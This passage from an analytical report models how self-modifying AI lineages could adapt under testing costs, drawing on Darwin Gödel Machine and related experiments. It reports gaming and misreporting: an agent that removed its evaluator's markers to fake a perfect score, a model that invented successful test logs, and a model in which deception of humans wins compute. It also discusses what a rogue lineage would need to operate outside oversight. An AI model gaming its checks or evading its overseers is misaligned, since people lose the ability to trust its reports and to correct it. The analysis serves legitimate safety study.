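The values below are not in the paper. They come from putting its simulation settings, $\lambda = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, into the formula:

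| Variants $n$ | Rate $\kappa$ | Cost at $c = 1$ | Cost at $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0.82 | **2.43** | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.85 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 3.41 | **1.11** |
| 5 | 1.30 | 4.61 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 7.70 | 1.40 |

When testing a variant costs as much as a generation of learning, the agent does best with one variant. At a tenth of that cost it does best with three, although it does almost as well with any number from two to five. At a hundredth, the best number is 11, with a cost of 0.77. So if the cost per test falls to a hundredth of its original level and the agent always chooses the number of variants with the lowest cost, it tests 11 times as many variants but adapts only 75 percent faster per generation.

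The best number of variants also depends on the problem. At $c = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, Lo and Zhao find that it is nine for a reach of 1, five for 0.5 and three for 0.2. If learning closes 60 percent of the gap by itself, these numbers fall to seven, two and one. For very hard problems, such as $\rho = 0.005$, the agent shouldn't search at all.

*TurboEvolve* (2026), on language models that search for better computer programs, gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to produce more candidates when the search stalls and fewer when it is going well. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about hard problems. In Lo and Zhao's model, a hard problem limits every variant, so further attempts are mostly wasted. *TurboEvolve* assumes that a stalled search is stuck near a mediocre solution and that one of many new attempts might escape. Both situations seem possible, and an agent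 may not know which one it is in.

Experiments haven't found a generally best number either. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary search methods on five optimization tasks, varying the number of independent searches and the number of steps in each. The best way to divide a fixed budget depended on the method, the task and the size of the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single search was the best of the three with forty.

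The fastest choice can differ from the cheapest one if the agent can test its variants in parallel. Adding parallel tests doesn't make a generation longer, so an agent that cares only about speed should run as many as it can afford. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI, which in September 2026 had about 10,000 agents work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. The agents found the solution in about 88 hours, and checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

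If the agent has to test its variants one after another, a generation takes time proportional to $1+cn$. The adaptation rate per unit of time is then $\kappa/(1+cn)$, which equals $1/C(n)$, so the number of variants that minimizes $C(n)$ also gives the fastest adaptation. At $c = 1$, an agent that tests ten variants in sequence adapts only about a third as fast as an agent that tests one. Whether a rogue lineage can test variants in parallel depends mostly on how many machines it controls. Extra machines let it run more tests at once, but they don't reduce the computing time that each test uses.

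### When the evaluator rewards the wrong behavior

So far the evaluator has correctly identified the best variant. In their last theorem, Lo and Zhao assume it favors a wrong behavior $\tilde p$, so search and learning both move the agent toward $\tilde p$, while natural selection still depends on what actually works. The agent approaches $\tilde p$ exactly as fast as it would have approached the right behavior, and testing more variants only gets it there sooner. It then scores nearly perfectly on the test, but its true regret stays at a fixed level above zero.

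Natural selection can correct the mistake, because copies with the right behavior still multiply faster. But the population recovers at a rate of only twice the remaining regret, so small errors in a test last the longest. Suppose the best value of $f$ is 0.6 and the evaluator favors 0.55. The searching copies reach 0.55 within a few generations, where their regret is 0.005. Copies with the right behavior, starting at one in 10,000, then need about 1,800 generations to make up half the population. If the evaluator favored 0.3 instead, they would need only about 48 generations, because the searching copies would do much worse.

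This correction also requires that some copies kept the right behavior. If a lineage overwrites every machine with the winner of its tests, no such copies remain, so natural selection cannot make the correction.

An agent can also go wrong by tampering with the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers its evaluator relied on. Harris considers a related case in which an AI gets more computing power from people both by being capable and by deceiving them. Under certain conditions, evolution then drives capability and deception to their highest reachable levels. Natural selection doesn't remove the deception because the fitness gain from it is real, not a measurement error. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests instead of human judgment. AIs could still game the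 tests, but they would no longer get computing power for deceiving people.

### If most variants are harmful

The assumption that every variant moves in the right direction is probably the least realistic part of the model. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and tested each rewrite on 600 questions not used for selection. The first rewrite often helped, because the initial instructions were a single sentence. On one task, classifying questions by topic, 75 to 100 percent of first rewrites were improvements. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the previous version. The assumption may therefore hold for a crude starting point, but it fails once the easy improvements have been made.

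Other kinds of changes show a similar pattern. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) collected 935 changes to the designs of AI systems. Between 51 and 72 percent were harmful, depending on the type of change, and 15.3 percent were beneficial in the less selective part of the data. Many of these changes were ablations, in which researchers remove a part to see what it contributes, so the harmful share is probably higher than it would be for changes meant as improvements. Unguided changes can be much worse. Hintze sampled 60 offspring from three generations of a minimal self-copying language model, and none of the 17 that carried a mutation could reproduce.

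Deliberate self-modification lies somewhere in between. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyzes the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In three runs on a benchmark of software problems, the average edit changed the score by +1.1, −0.7 and +0.1 percentage points. A typical edit in the main run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. In the run with the +0.1 average, every working child replaced its parent, whatever its score. That run started at 20 percent and never got above 23.3 percent in 80 rounds. The main run, in which high scorers were more likely to become parents, reached 50 percent. A simulation in which edits had no effect on average, but varied as much as the real ones did, reproduced both results. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so it doesn't rule out other explanations, but selection alone would be enough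 to produce the progress.

Changing the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that only 15 percent of variants help, each by a random share of the gap as before, and that a perfect evaluator rejects the rest. This version is not in Lo and Zhao's paper, but it keeps their $\lambda = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The gain from ten variants is then 0.311, about what a single variant gives in the original model. At $c = 0.1$ the best number of variants rises from 3 to 9, and the cost of adaptation rises from 1.11 to 2.39. At $c = 1$ searching is no longer worthwhile, because the cost is 4.75 with learning alone and rises to 6.61 with even one variant.

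The price of a test therefore matters more than the original model suggests. When nearly every variant is an improvement, an agent can skip the tests and still do well. When most variants are harmful, it needs tests just to avoid getting worse. (Even the changed version is generous, since learning still always moves in the right direction.)

### If the tests are noisy

The evaluator in the model also never makes random mistakes. Random mistakes favor whichever variant happens to be lucky, whereas a wrong target biases every choice in the same direction. An extra variant always speeds up adaptation in the model, but it can make the agent worse when tests are noisy.

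Hu and Tang prove this when all variants are equally and slightly harmful. An agent that adopts the top scorer whenever it appears to beat the current version will sometimes adopt a harmful variant by luck, and this happens more often as it tests more variants. Suppose each variant is truly 2 points worse and each test has an independent random error of 5 points. A single variant appears better 34 percent of the time. With ten variants, at least one appears better 99 percent of the time. The agent then loses 2 points in almost every generation while recording steady progress.

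In the main experiment, the final test scores overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the models tested each rewrite on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256. One newer model, which started from good instructions, had a reported gain of 12.5 points on the question-classification task with 16 test questions, but its true accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

However, more accurate tests didn't always lead to better results. With 256 questions instead of 16, the true gain of a small model rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points on question classification but didn't clearly improve on school mathematics. Hu and Tang also studied GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and error. With the same budget, it built up a pool of 91 candidates when it tested them on 16 questions and 9 when it tested them on 256. The true gains were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. This fits the flat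 peak in the earlier example of dividing 10,000 task runs, where quite different numbers of variants gave nearly the same gain.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found the same kind of luck in an evolutionary search over small coding systems. The search scored each candidate once on 25 problems, so solving one problem by luck added 4 points. When the researchers repeated their evaluations five times and averaged the results, scores dropped by 5 to 7 percent. The system with the highest average did not come from the run with the highest scores during the search.

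### Mutation and the size of the population

Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation, so if no copy starts with $f = 0.6$, natural selection alone never produces one. With mutation, an adapted copy could appear by chance, and would do so sooner in a larger population.

The model can't show that effect, because its formulas for the adaptation rate don't include the number of copies. It treats the population as so large that exactly a fraction $f$ of the copies choose A, which also removes drift. Its results fit the claim that census size matters little, but they aren't evidence for it, because the model assumes it from the start.

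The same is true of Harris, whose model is otherwise quite different. It describes a tree in which each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities. The population in the next generation is

$$y(t+1) = QF\,y(t)$$

where $y$ lists the amount of each program, $F$ multiplies each amount by the program's fitness, and $Q$ divides the offspring among the designs that the parent can produce. Nobody in this model pays for a test, and nothing ensures that successors are better than their parents. If every program designs one slightly worse successor, average fitness can fall all the way to zero.

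A program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of its descendants. A program that does well itself but designs poor successors is therefore eventually outcompeted. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. Good designs then can't disappear, because their locked copies multiply faster than everything less fit. The locked-copy condition seems easy to meet for software, which can copy itself exactly, but the theorem doesn't establish how long average fitness takes to approach that level.

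A rare successor could take very long to appear in a real population. Harris's model tracks shares of the population instead of individual copies, so a successor that a program designs with a probability of one in a billion immediately receives about a billionth of the offspring and can grow from there. A real lineage has to produce that successor first. If each of a million copies designed one new successor per generation, the lineage would wait about a thousand generations on average. With a thousand copies, it would wait about a million generations. More copies shorten the wait only because each copy tries something new.

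## Self-modifying coding agents and the price of testing each version

Coding agents that rewrite their own code already follow the cycle in Lo and Zhao's model. They make variants, pay to test them and build on the ones that do well. Each agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the program around the model that manages its calls, tools and memory. The scaffold is ordinary source code, so an agent that can edit software can also edit its own scaffold.

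In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody knows how to find such proofs for realistic software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. Their agent makes the change first, and a control program then runs the new version on programming tasks to measure its performance.

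### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A run starts from a single agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In the main experiment its language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed the same throughout, so only the scaffold evolved. Each new agent takes four steps:

1. The control program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
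2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The control program tests the child on programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the project pass tests it hasn't seen.

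High scorers are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. If an agent has passed a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that passes 50 percent of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that passes 20 percent gets 0.047. After the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, so the two are about equally likely to be the next parent.

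The main run produced 80 children. The best agent solved 50.0 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent. The best human-designed open-source agent, by Zhang and colleagues' criteria, solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks. Among other things, the evolved agent could view part of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one. Its ancestors included two agents that had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that built only on the current top scorer would have missed this line of descent.

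Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler versions, both on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages. These are the best scores in percent, on the subsets of tasks that guided the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
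| Always edits the latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |

All versions went through the same number of rounds, but on SWE-bench the full system cost about $22,000, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each. One reason is that only children that can still edit code go on to the longer tests, and the full system had 41 of these out of 80, compared with 26 in each of the cheaper runs. The full system therefore had more working variants to choose from as well as a better way of choosing. More money might not have closed the performance gap, though, since the version in which the starting agent makes every edit improved early and then leveled off.

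The 38.0 percent score on Polyglot probably overstates the agent's ability. The search compared agents on 50 tasks, and on those the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. On the full set of 225 tasks it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, so the gain was about a third smaller. Some of the difference may be due to chance in which 50 tasks were sampled, but picking the highest of many noisy scores would also be expected to inflate the result.

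### What one tested child cost

The SWE-bench run tested children in stages. Each child first attempted 10 tasks, which was enough to show whether it could still edit code. Those that could went on to attempt another 50. A child that solved more than 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted 140 more, for a total of 200.

The run took about two weeks. Dividing $22,000 by 80 children gives $275 per child, or about $540 per working child.

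Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or $5.83 per task, which makes it possible to work out roughly how much of the bill went on testing:

- The 41 working children attempted at least 60 tasks each, for 41 × $350 = $14,350.
- The 39 broken children attempted up to 10 tasks each, for at most 39 × $58 = $2,275.
- Together that is $16,625, or 76 percent of the bill.
- Each child that reached the last stage added about $817.

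This is a rough estimate. The same calculation gives $12,250 for a run with 26 working children, but those runs cost about $10,000. Broken children probably cost less than $58 each to test, since an agent that can't edit files may stop early. Even if testing them had cost nothing, testing the working children on their first 60 tasks would make up 65 percent of the $22,000. Three quarters is a reasonable guess for the share spent on all testing, and it may well have been higher, because the better agents used more computing per task than the starting agent.

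If testing took three quarters of the money, each child cost about $70 to make, as much as 12 task runs. An agent that skipped testing could therefore have made about four times as many variants for the same money, but half of them would have been unable to edit code.

### Candidates times tasks

The bill grows so quickly because it is a product. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, put it in one line: testing $M$ candidates on $N$ tasks takes $M \times N$ task runs. At the 2025 price of $5.83, testing 80 children without stages would have cost:

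| Tasks per child | Task runs | Cost | Test error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | $4,700 | 15.8 |
| 60 | 4,800 | $28,000 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 16,000 | $93,000 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 40,000 | $233,000 | 2.2 |

The last column treats every task run as a coin toss, as in the earlier example of dividing 10,000 task runs. The real error is somewhat smaller when all children attempt the same tasks, because no child gets an easier set.

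Each additional candidate requires $N$ more task runs, and $N$ must grow as the lineage improves if the remaining improvements are small. An analysis of the public logs by He found that the average edit in the main run raised the score by only 1.1 points. Getting the test error down to 1 point would mean testing a child on 2,500 tasks, at a cost of about $14,600. SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark used in these experiments, has only 500 tasks. In practice the system relied on occasional edits that helped enough to be detected with even 60 tasks.

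The price of a task run can change much faster than this arithmetic suggests. In the same 2025 experiments, 60 Polyglot tasks with a smaller language model cost $5, a seventieth of the SWE-bench price. In 2026, Ren and colleagues, whose own method doesn't use task scores, reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. A rerun that included 810 task runs took 43 hours and cost about $45. At the reported 0.58 new agents per hour, it produced about 25 agents, so each cost about $1.80 to make and test.

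That is about 150 times less than the $275 of the original run, with a similar number of tasks per child. Over three such runs, the best agent solved an average of 86.7 percent of the tasks, up from 60.0 percent at the start. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the drop in cost doesn't come only from lower prices. Still, the drop makes a cost per test from 2025 a poor guide to what a lineage could afford now.

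### One budget for making and testing agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks as soon as the agent is created. An agent can fail nine tasks in a row and still be tested on the next one before an older, more promising agent is tested again. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, instead treat the run as a single budget. After every task run, their program decides whether to create another agent or test an existing one on one more task.

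After $N$ task runs, the program makes a new agent if there are no more than $N^{0.6}$ so far. That allows about 24 agents after 200 task runs, 55 after 800 and 220 after 8,000, so the average number of runs per agent rises from 8 to 15 to 36. With ten times as many task runs, the program makes about four times as many agents and tests each about two and a half times as much.

Robertson's rule for testing bulls is close to the rule used by Wang and colleagues. It makes the number of daughters per bull proportional to the square root of the total number of daughters, so the number of bulls also grows as that total to the power 0.5. Wang and colleagues took their rule from work on a different problem, in which a gambler chooses between playing a familiar slot machine again and trying a new one.

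The program uses *Thompson sampling* to decide which agent to test next. For each agent, it randomly draws one value from the range of true pass rates that would fit the agent's record, then tests the agent with the highest draw. An agent with a short record has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes very high.

Suppose one agent has passed 6 of 10 tasks. A new agent, whose pass rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, draws a higher number 42 percent of the time. An agent that has failed all 9 of its tasks does so about 3 times in 1,000. The program therefore soon stops spending its budget on the failing agent without formally rejecting it, and still gives new agents a chance. As the budget runs out, the program gives past results more weight, so the draws stay closer to each agent's record.

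The program chooses a parent by the same lottery, but it uses the combined passes and failures of an agent and all of its descendants, much as dairy breeders judged a bull by his daughters. Combining these results requires no further tests, since the program has already tested the descendants.

An agent's own score was a weak guide to how well its descendants would do. Wang and colleagues looked at finished runs and compared the prediction each system would have made for an agent with the best score any of its descendants reached. On SWE-bench, when predictions based on more tests were given more weight, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses the agent's own score, and 0.78 for the pooled record. With equal weights the difference was much smaller, at 0.41 and 0.51. On Polyglot, the pooled record did clearly better with either weighting.

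### Results with the same number of task runs

Wang and colleagues gave three systems 800 task runs each. The third was the Self-Improving Coding Agent, an earlier system that always builds on its top scorer and tests each new agent on the whole set of tasks. All of them started from the same agent, which solved 40.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and 20.3 percent of the Polyglot tasks:

| System | SWE-bench (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU-hours |
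|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but only by two tasks out of about 60 on each benchmark. A second run could easily have reversed that. The time saving is much larger. It comes partly from running tests and edits in parallel without waiting for a whole batch to finish, which makes a run faster but doesn't reduce the number of task runs.

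In 2026, Ren and colleagues reran each system three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Huxley-Gödel Machine averaged 88.3 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7 percent, a difference of one task in 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine again took much less time, 16 hours compared with 43, and it cost $30 compared with $45.

By the reported pace of self-modification, it also made about 59 agents with its 800 task runs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made about 25 with 810. The number of variants more than doubled, and the result hardly changed. The earlier bell-curve example predicts something like this, since the gain is nearly flat over a wide range of ways to split a budget. (The two systems also choose parents differently, so this isn't a clean test of the number of variants.)

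Testing in parallel introduced a new kind of error. Agents finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones, so a new agent's first results are mostly successes. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did steadily worse on later ones. The bias had almost disappeared once an agent had more than 50 results, but agents averaged 15 tasks each, and many never reached 50.

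The largest run used 8,000 task attempts across all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It raised the score of an agent built on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent, higher than any human-designed agent for that model had scored.

### Using the same test twice

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) gets more out of each task run by using the run's log as well as its score. It keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for dividing the budget but changes what an agent sees before it edits itself.

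In the older systems, the agent works from a log of one failed task. It has to guess which part of its scaffold caused the failure, and it may fix a problem specific to that task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also give the agent two logs to compare, either from the same agent on different tasks or from agents in different branches of the family tree on the same task. The logs already exist, so the comparison needs no further task runs.

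A small example shows why comparing failures could help. Suppose a task requires four abilities, such as finding the right file, understanding it, changing it and checking the result, and the agent fails because one of them is defective. From one failure, the agent has a one in four chance of guessing the defect. If the same defect makes it fail a second task that shares only two of those abilities, its chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model. In their simulations, the advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine disappears if the comparison doesn't improve the guess.

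They then gave both systems 200 task runs and 24 new agents, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| Benchmark | Starting agent (%) | Huxley-Gödel Machine (%) | Mendel Gödel Machine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |

Running times were similar, and so was the amount of text the models processed per step. The difference on SWE-bench is three tasks out of 60, which could be chance. The nine-task difference on Polyglot is less likely to be chance.

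Even so, single runs seem to vary quite a lot. When Liu and colleagues switched off the comparison between branches but kept the one between tasks, the Polyglot score was 74.6 percent, lower than the 77.9 percent of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither comparison. Luck seems the simpler explanation for a gap of a few points, though comparing tasks may be harmful by itself. The paper lists the small number of repeated runs among its limitations.

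If the Polyglot result holds up, improvement depends on more than the number of variants tested. Both systems tested the same number of variants with the same number of task runs, but the Mendel Gödel Machine improved about one and a half times as much as the other. In terms of the Price equation, it raises the average difference between offspring and parent, whereas testing more variants strengthens selection. It still needs tests because it compares their logs. Early in a run, when there are few logs, it behaves like its predecessor.

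### How well benchmark scores carry over

The researchers want an agent that is good at programming and at improving itself. Every score in these experiments is a proxy for that, because it measures how many benchmark tasks the agent solves. One way to check the proxy is to test the finished agent on tasks that were not used in its evolution.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine did well on this check. Its best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent.

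The 2026 reruns gave quite different results. Ren and colleagues found that with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both the Darwin and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained more than 26 points on the benchmark that guided their evolution, but their scores on two other benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the gains on the other benchmarks ranged from 0 to 8 points. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the SWE-bench Pro score of an agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had evolved on Polyglot fell slightly, from 16.7 to 13.3 percent, while the score of the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent rose to 26.7 percent.

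One possible reason for the change is that the 2025 agent lacked basic tools, such as the ability to edit one line without rewriting the file, which helps with almost any programming task. Once an agent has these tools, more of the remaining gains may be specific to the benchmark. Selection on a fixed set of tasks would then become less useful to a lineage over time, even if the scores kept rising.

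### The falsified perfect score

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text instead of calling the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes a case in which the model invented a log of successful software tests. The log became part of its context, and the model later took it as proof that its changes worked.

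To select against invented tool calls, the researchers needed to detect them automatically. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its scaffold wrote special markers into the log. A model that invents a tool call tends to copy the look of earlier real ones, including the markers, so the scoring program counted any markers in the model's own text as an invented call. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without invented calls and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three tasks.

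The run lasted 150 rounds. One agent reached 1.67 with changes that addressed the problem, for example by removing a tool result from the text if the tool had never run. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, by removing the markers despite instructions not to change them. Its language model could still invent tool results, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the scoring program found nothing.

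Selection caused the proxy test to fail here. A clean log is decent evidence that the model isn't inventing results as long as agents leave the markers alone. But an agent can get a clean log, and the same score, by either no longer inventing results or no longer producing the markers. Removing the markers was also the easier change, which may be why it took only two edits.

Longer tests wouldn't have caught the error because it isn't random. This agent would have scored perfectly on 3,000 tasks as well as on three. Testing more variants makes such a failure more likely. If each new agent had a 1 percent chance of finding a shortcut like this, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one of 150 would find one, and selection would then favor that agent over those that didn't use a shortcut.

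The agent may not have meant to cheat. Its comment in the code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, an ordinary programming change. Selection favors the change whatever the reason for it. Hiding the scoring code from the agents helped somewhat. Zhang and colleagues report that tampering was more frequent when the agents could see the scoring code, but this agent broke the test without ever seeing it.

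People found the problem by reading the agent's changes in the archive, which, as Sakana AI explains, records every edit. The score itself showed no sign of it.

### What a rogue lineage would have to supply itself

These systems already have several features of a rogue AI lineage. Their agents differ in ways they pass on, descendants build on earlier changes, and the budget limits how many variants get tested. The loop is simple enough that a capable rogue agent could presumably set up something like it, but researchers provided nearly everything around the loop.

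Researchers paid for these runs. At 2026 prices a small run costs less than a hundred dollars, so money may not be much of an obstacle at this scale. All three systems leave the language model unchanged. A lineage that evolved its weights would have to pay for training each variant as well as testing it.

The tasks may be harder to replace. A SWE-bench task comes with reliable tests of success, written by the people who fixed the original problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed improvements could read these hidden tests. No comparable tests exist for staying undetected on someone else's server. A rogue lineage could use public coding benchmarks, but the 2026 reruns suggest that the gains might not carry over even to other coding benchmarks.

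Researchers also provided the sandbox, a computing environment in which an agent can't touch outside systems. Liu and colleagues' sandboxes had no network access. About half of the children in the main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine were broken, and testing each one cost at most about $58. If a lineage tests variants on the live internet, a broken one could delete the lineage's files, lose access to a machine or lead investigators to the other copies.

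A lineage could build its own sandboxes, where failures would again have few consequences, but it couldn't reset the outside world between trials. The theory behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine assumes that an agent's chance of passing a task doesn't depend on when it tries or on what happened before. Wang and colleagues can rely on this because they restore the test environment each time. A company that has just discovered an intruder will change its passwords, so the next variant faces a different test from the last one.

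The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the program that keeps the archive and chooses the parents. An agent that falsifies its score can improve its chance of being chosen, but it can't delete its competitors or make itself the only parent. In a rogue lineage, the agents would probably write and run this program themselves. They would need to protect it from their own descendants and detect falsified scores without a person reading the code.

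## Partial and batched tests that lower the price of a variant

Testing accounted for roughly three quarters of the cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run. If a lineage could evaluate each variant with fewer task runs, the same budget would cover more variants. A lineage that changed its weights instead of its code could test thousands of variants in one batch on the same hardware.

### Six ways to test 80 scaffolds

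*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of testing scaffolds as they evolve. It uses two existing programs, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, in which a language model proposes modified scaffolds and the scores influence which ones it modifies next. A separate, smaller model does the tasks, so the scaffolds don't rewrite themselves.

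Each run made 80 proposals from the same starting scaffold. The four benchmarks tested answering questions (HotpotQA) and checking claims (HoVer) using several documents, reading comprehension with arithmetic (DROP), and following precise instructions (IFBench). Each benchmark had 300 search items for testing scaffolds during the run and about 300 others for scoring the scaffold chosen at the end. Luo and colleagues repeated every combination with three random seeds.

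Running 80 scaffolds on 300 items takes 24,000 task runs, which is the nominal full cost. The methods spend it as follows:

- Full testing runs every scaffold on all 300 items.
- Random testing runs each scaffold on a random half of the items.
- A cascade runs each scaffold on 20 percent of the items and gives a full test only to those that score in the top quarter.
- Successive halving gives the search no scores at all. Once all the scaffolds exist, it tests them in rounds, dropping the worst after each round and giving the survivors more items.
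- With no testing, the run simply returns the last scaffold that works.
- EvalAlloc, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, gives the search cheap partial scores and then uses successive halving for the final choice.

Successive halving needs fewer task runs because few scaffolds reach the long tests. In EvalAlloc's schedule, all 80 scaffolds would start with 30 items. The best 30 would continue to 60 items, the best 15 to 120 and the best 8 to all 300. Without earlier results to reuse, the schedule takes 2,400 + 900 + 900 + 1,440 = 5,640 task runs, or 23.5 percent of the 24,000 needed to test every scaffold on all 300 items.

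The table gives the average score over the four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost as a percentage of the nominal full cost:

| Testing method | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost (%) | AdaEvolve score | Cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.504 | 0 | 0.591 | 0 |
| Successive halving only | 0.678 | 22.0 | 0.640 | 23.1 |
| Random half | 0.691 | 42.4 | 0.689 | 49.3 |
| Cascade | 0.695 | 46.6 | 0.701 | 56.0 |
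| Full | 0.697 | 84.4 | 0.709 | 99.2 |
| EvalAlloc | 0.708 | 43.8 | 0.723 | 46.4 |

(Full testing costs only 84.4 percent on ShinkaEvolve because broken scaffolds cost nothing to test and ShinkaEvolve doesn't replace them.)

EvalAlloc did as well as full testing for about half the cost. It probably isn't better than full testing, because scores varied a lot between seeds. On HoVer with AdaEvolve, for example, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.062 for EvalAlloc and 0.090 for full testing. The two methods' four-benchmark averages differ by 0.011 on ShinkaEvolve and 0.014 on AdaEvolve. If the runs are independent, the standard errors of those differences are about 0.014 and 0.019. The evidence that EvalAlloc beats testing on a random half of the items is somewhat stronger, but still weak.

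Even a little testing is much better than none, partly because it catches scaffolds that barely work. On HotpotQA with ShinkaEvolve, the three untested runs averaged 0.463 with a standard deviation of 0.401, so one of them probably ended with a scaffold that got almost everything wrong.

Scores also help during the search. Luo and colleagues found that the quality of new scaffolds on DROP and HotpotQA stayed low and improved little when the search received no scores. Testing on a random half of the items kept quality close to that under full testing. Successive halving can only choose among existing scaffolds, which may be why it scored only 0.562 on HoVer with AdaEvolve, compared with 0.773 for full testing.

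The cascade would have cost 40 percent as much as full testing if exactly a quarter of the scaffolds had gone on to the remaining 240 items. It cost 56 percent on AdaEvolve, which implies that about 45 percent of them went on. This is probably because the cascade compares each scaffold with earlier ones, and later scaffolds tend to be better. The faster a lineage improves, the more of its variants would pass a threshold based on their ancestors' scores.

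### Why shared test items help

EvalAlloc tests most scaffolds on only 60 items, so the choice of items matters. Suppose scaffolds $a$ and $b$ each attempt $k$ items drawn at random. If both attempt the same items, the difference between their average scores has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\sigma_{ab}}{k}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of their results on single items and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to pass and fail the same items. If each scaffold gets its own random items, the covariance term disappears.

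If two scaffolds each pass 70 percent of items and get the same result on 90 percent of them, each variance is 0.21 and the covariance is 0.16, so the per-item difference has a variance of 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10. With 60 shared items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 4.1 points. With 60 separate items each, it is 8.4 points, and each scaffold would need about 250 items to match the precision of 60 shared items. Sharing helps because an unusually hard item lowers both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. Scaffolds that descend from the same ancestor tend to agree on most items, so the saving can be large.

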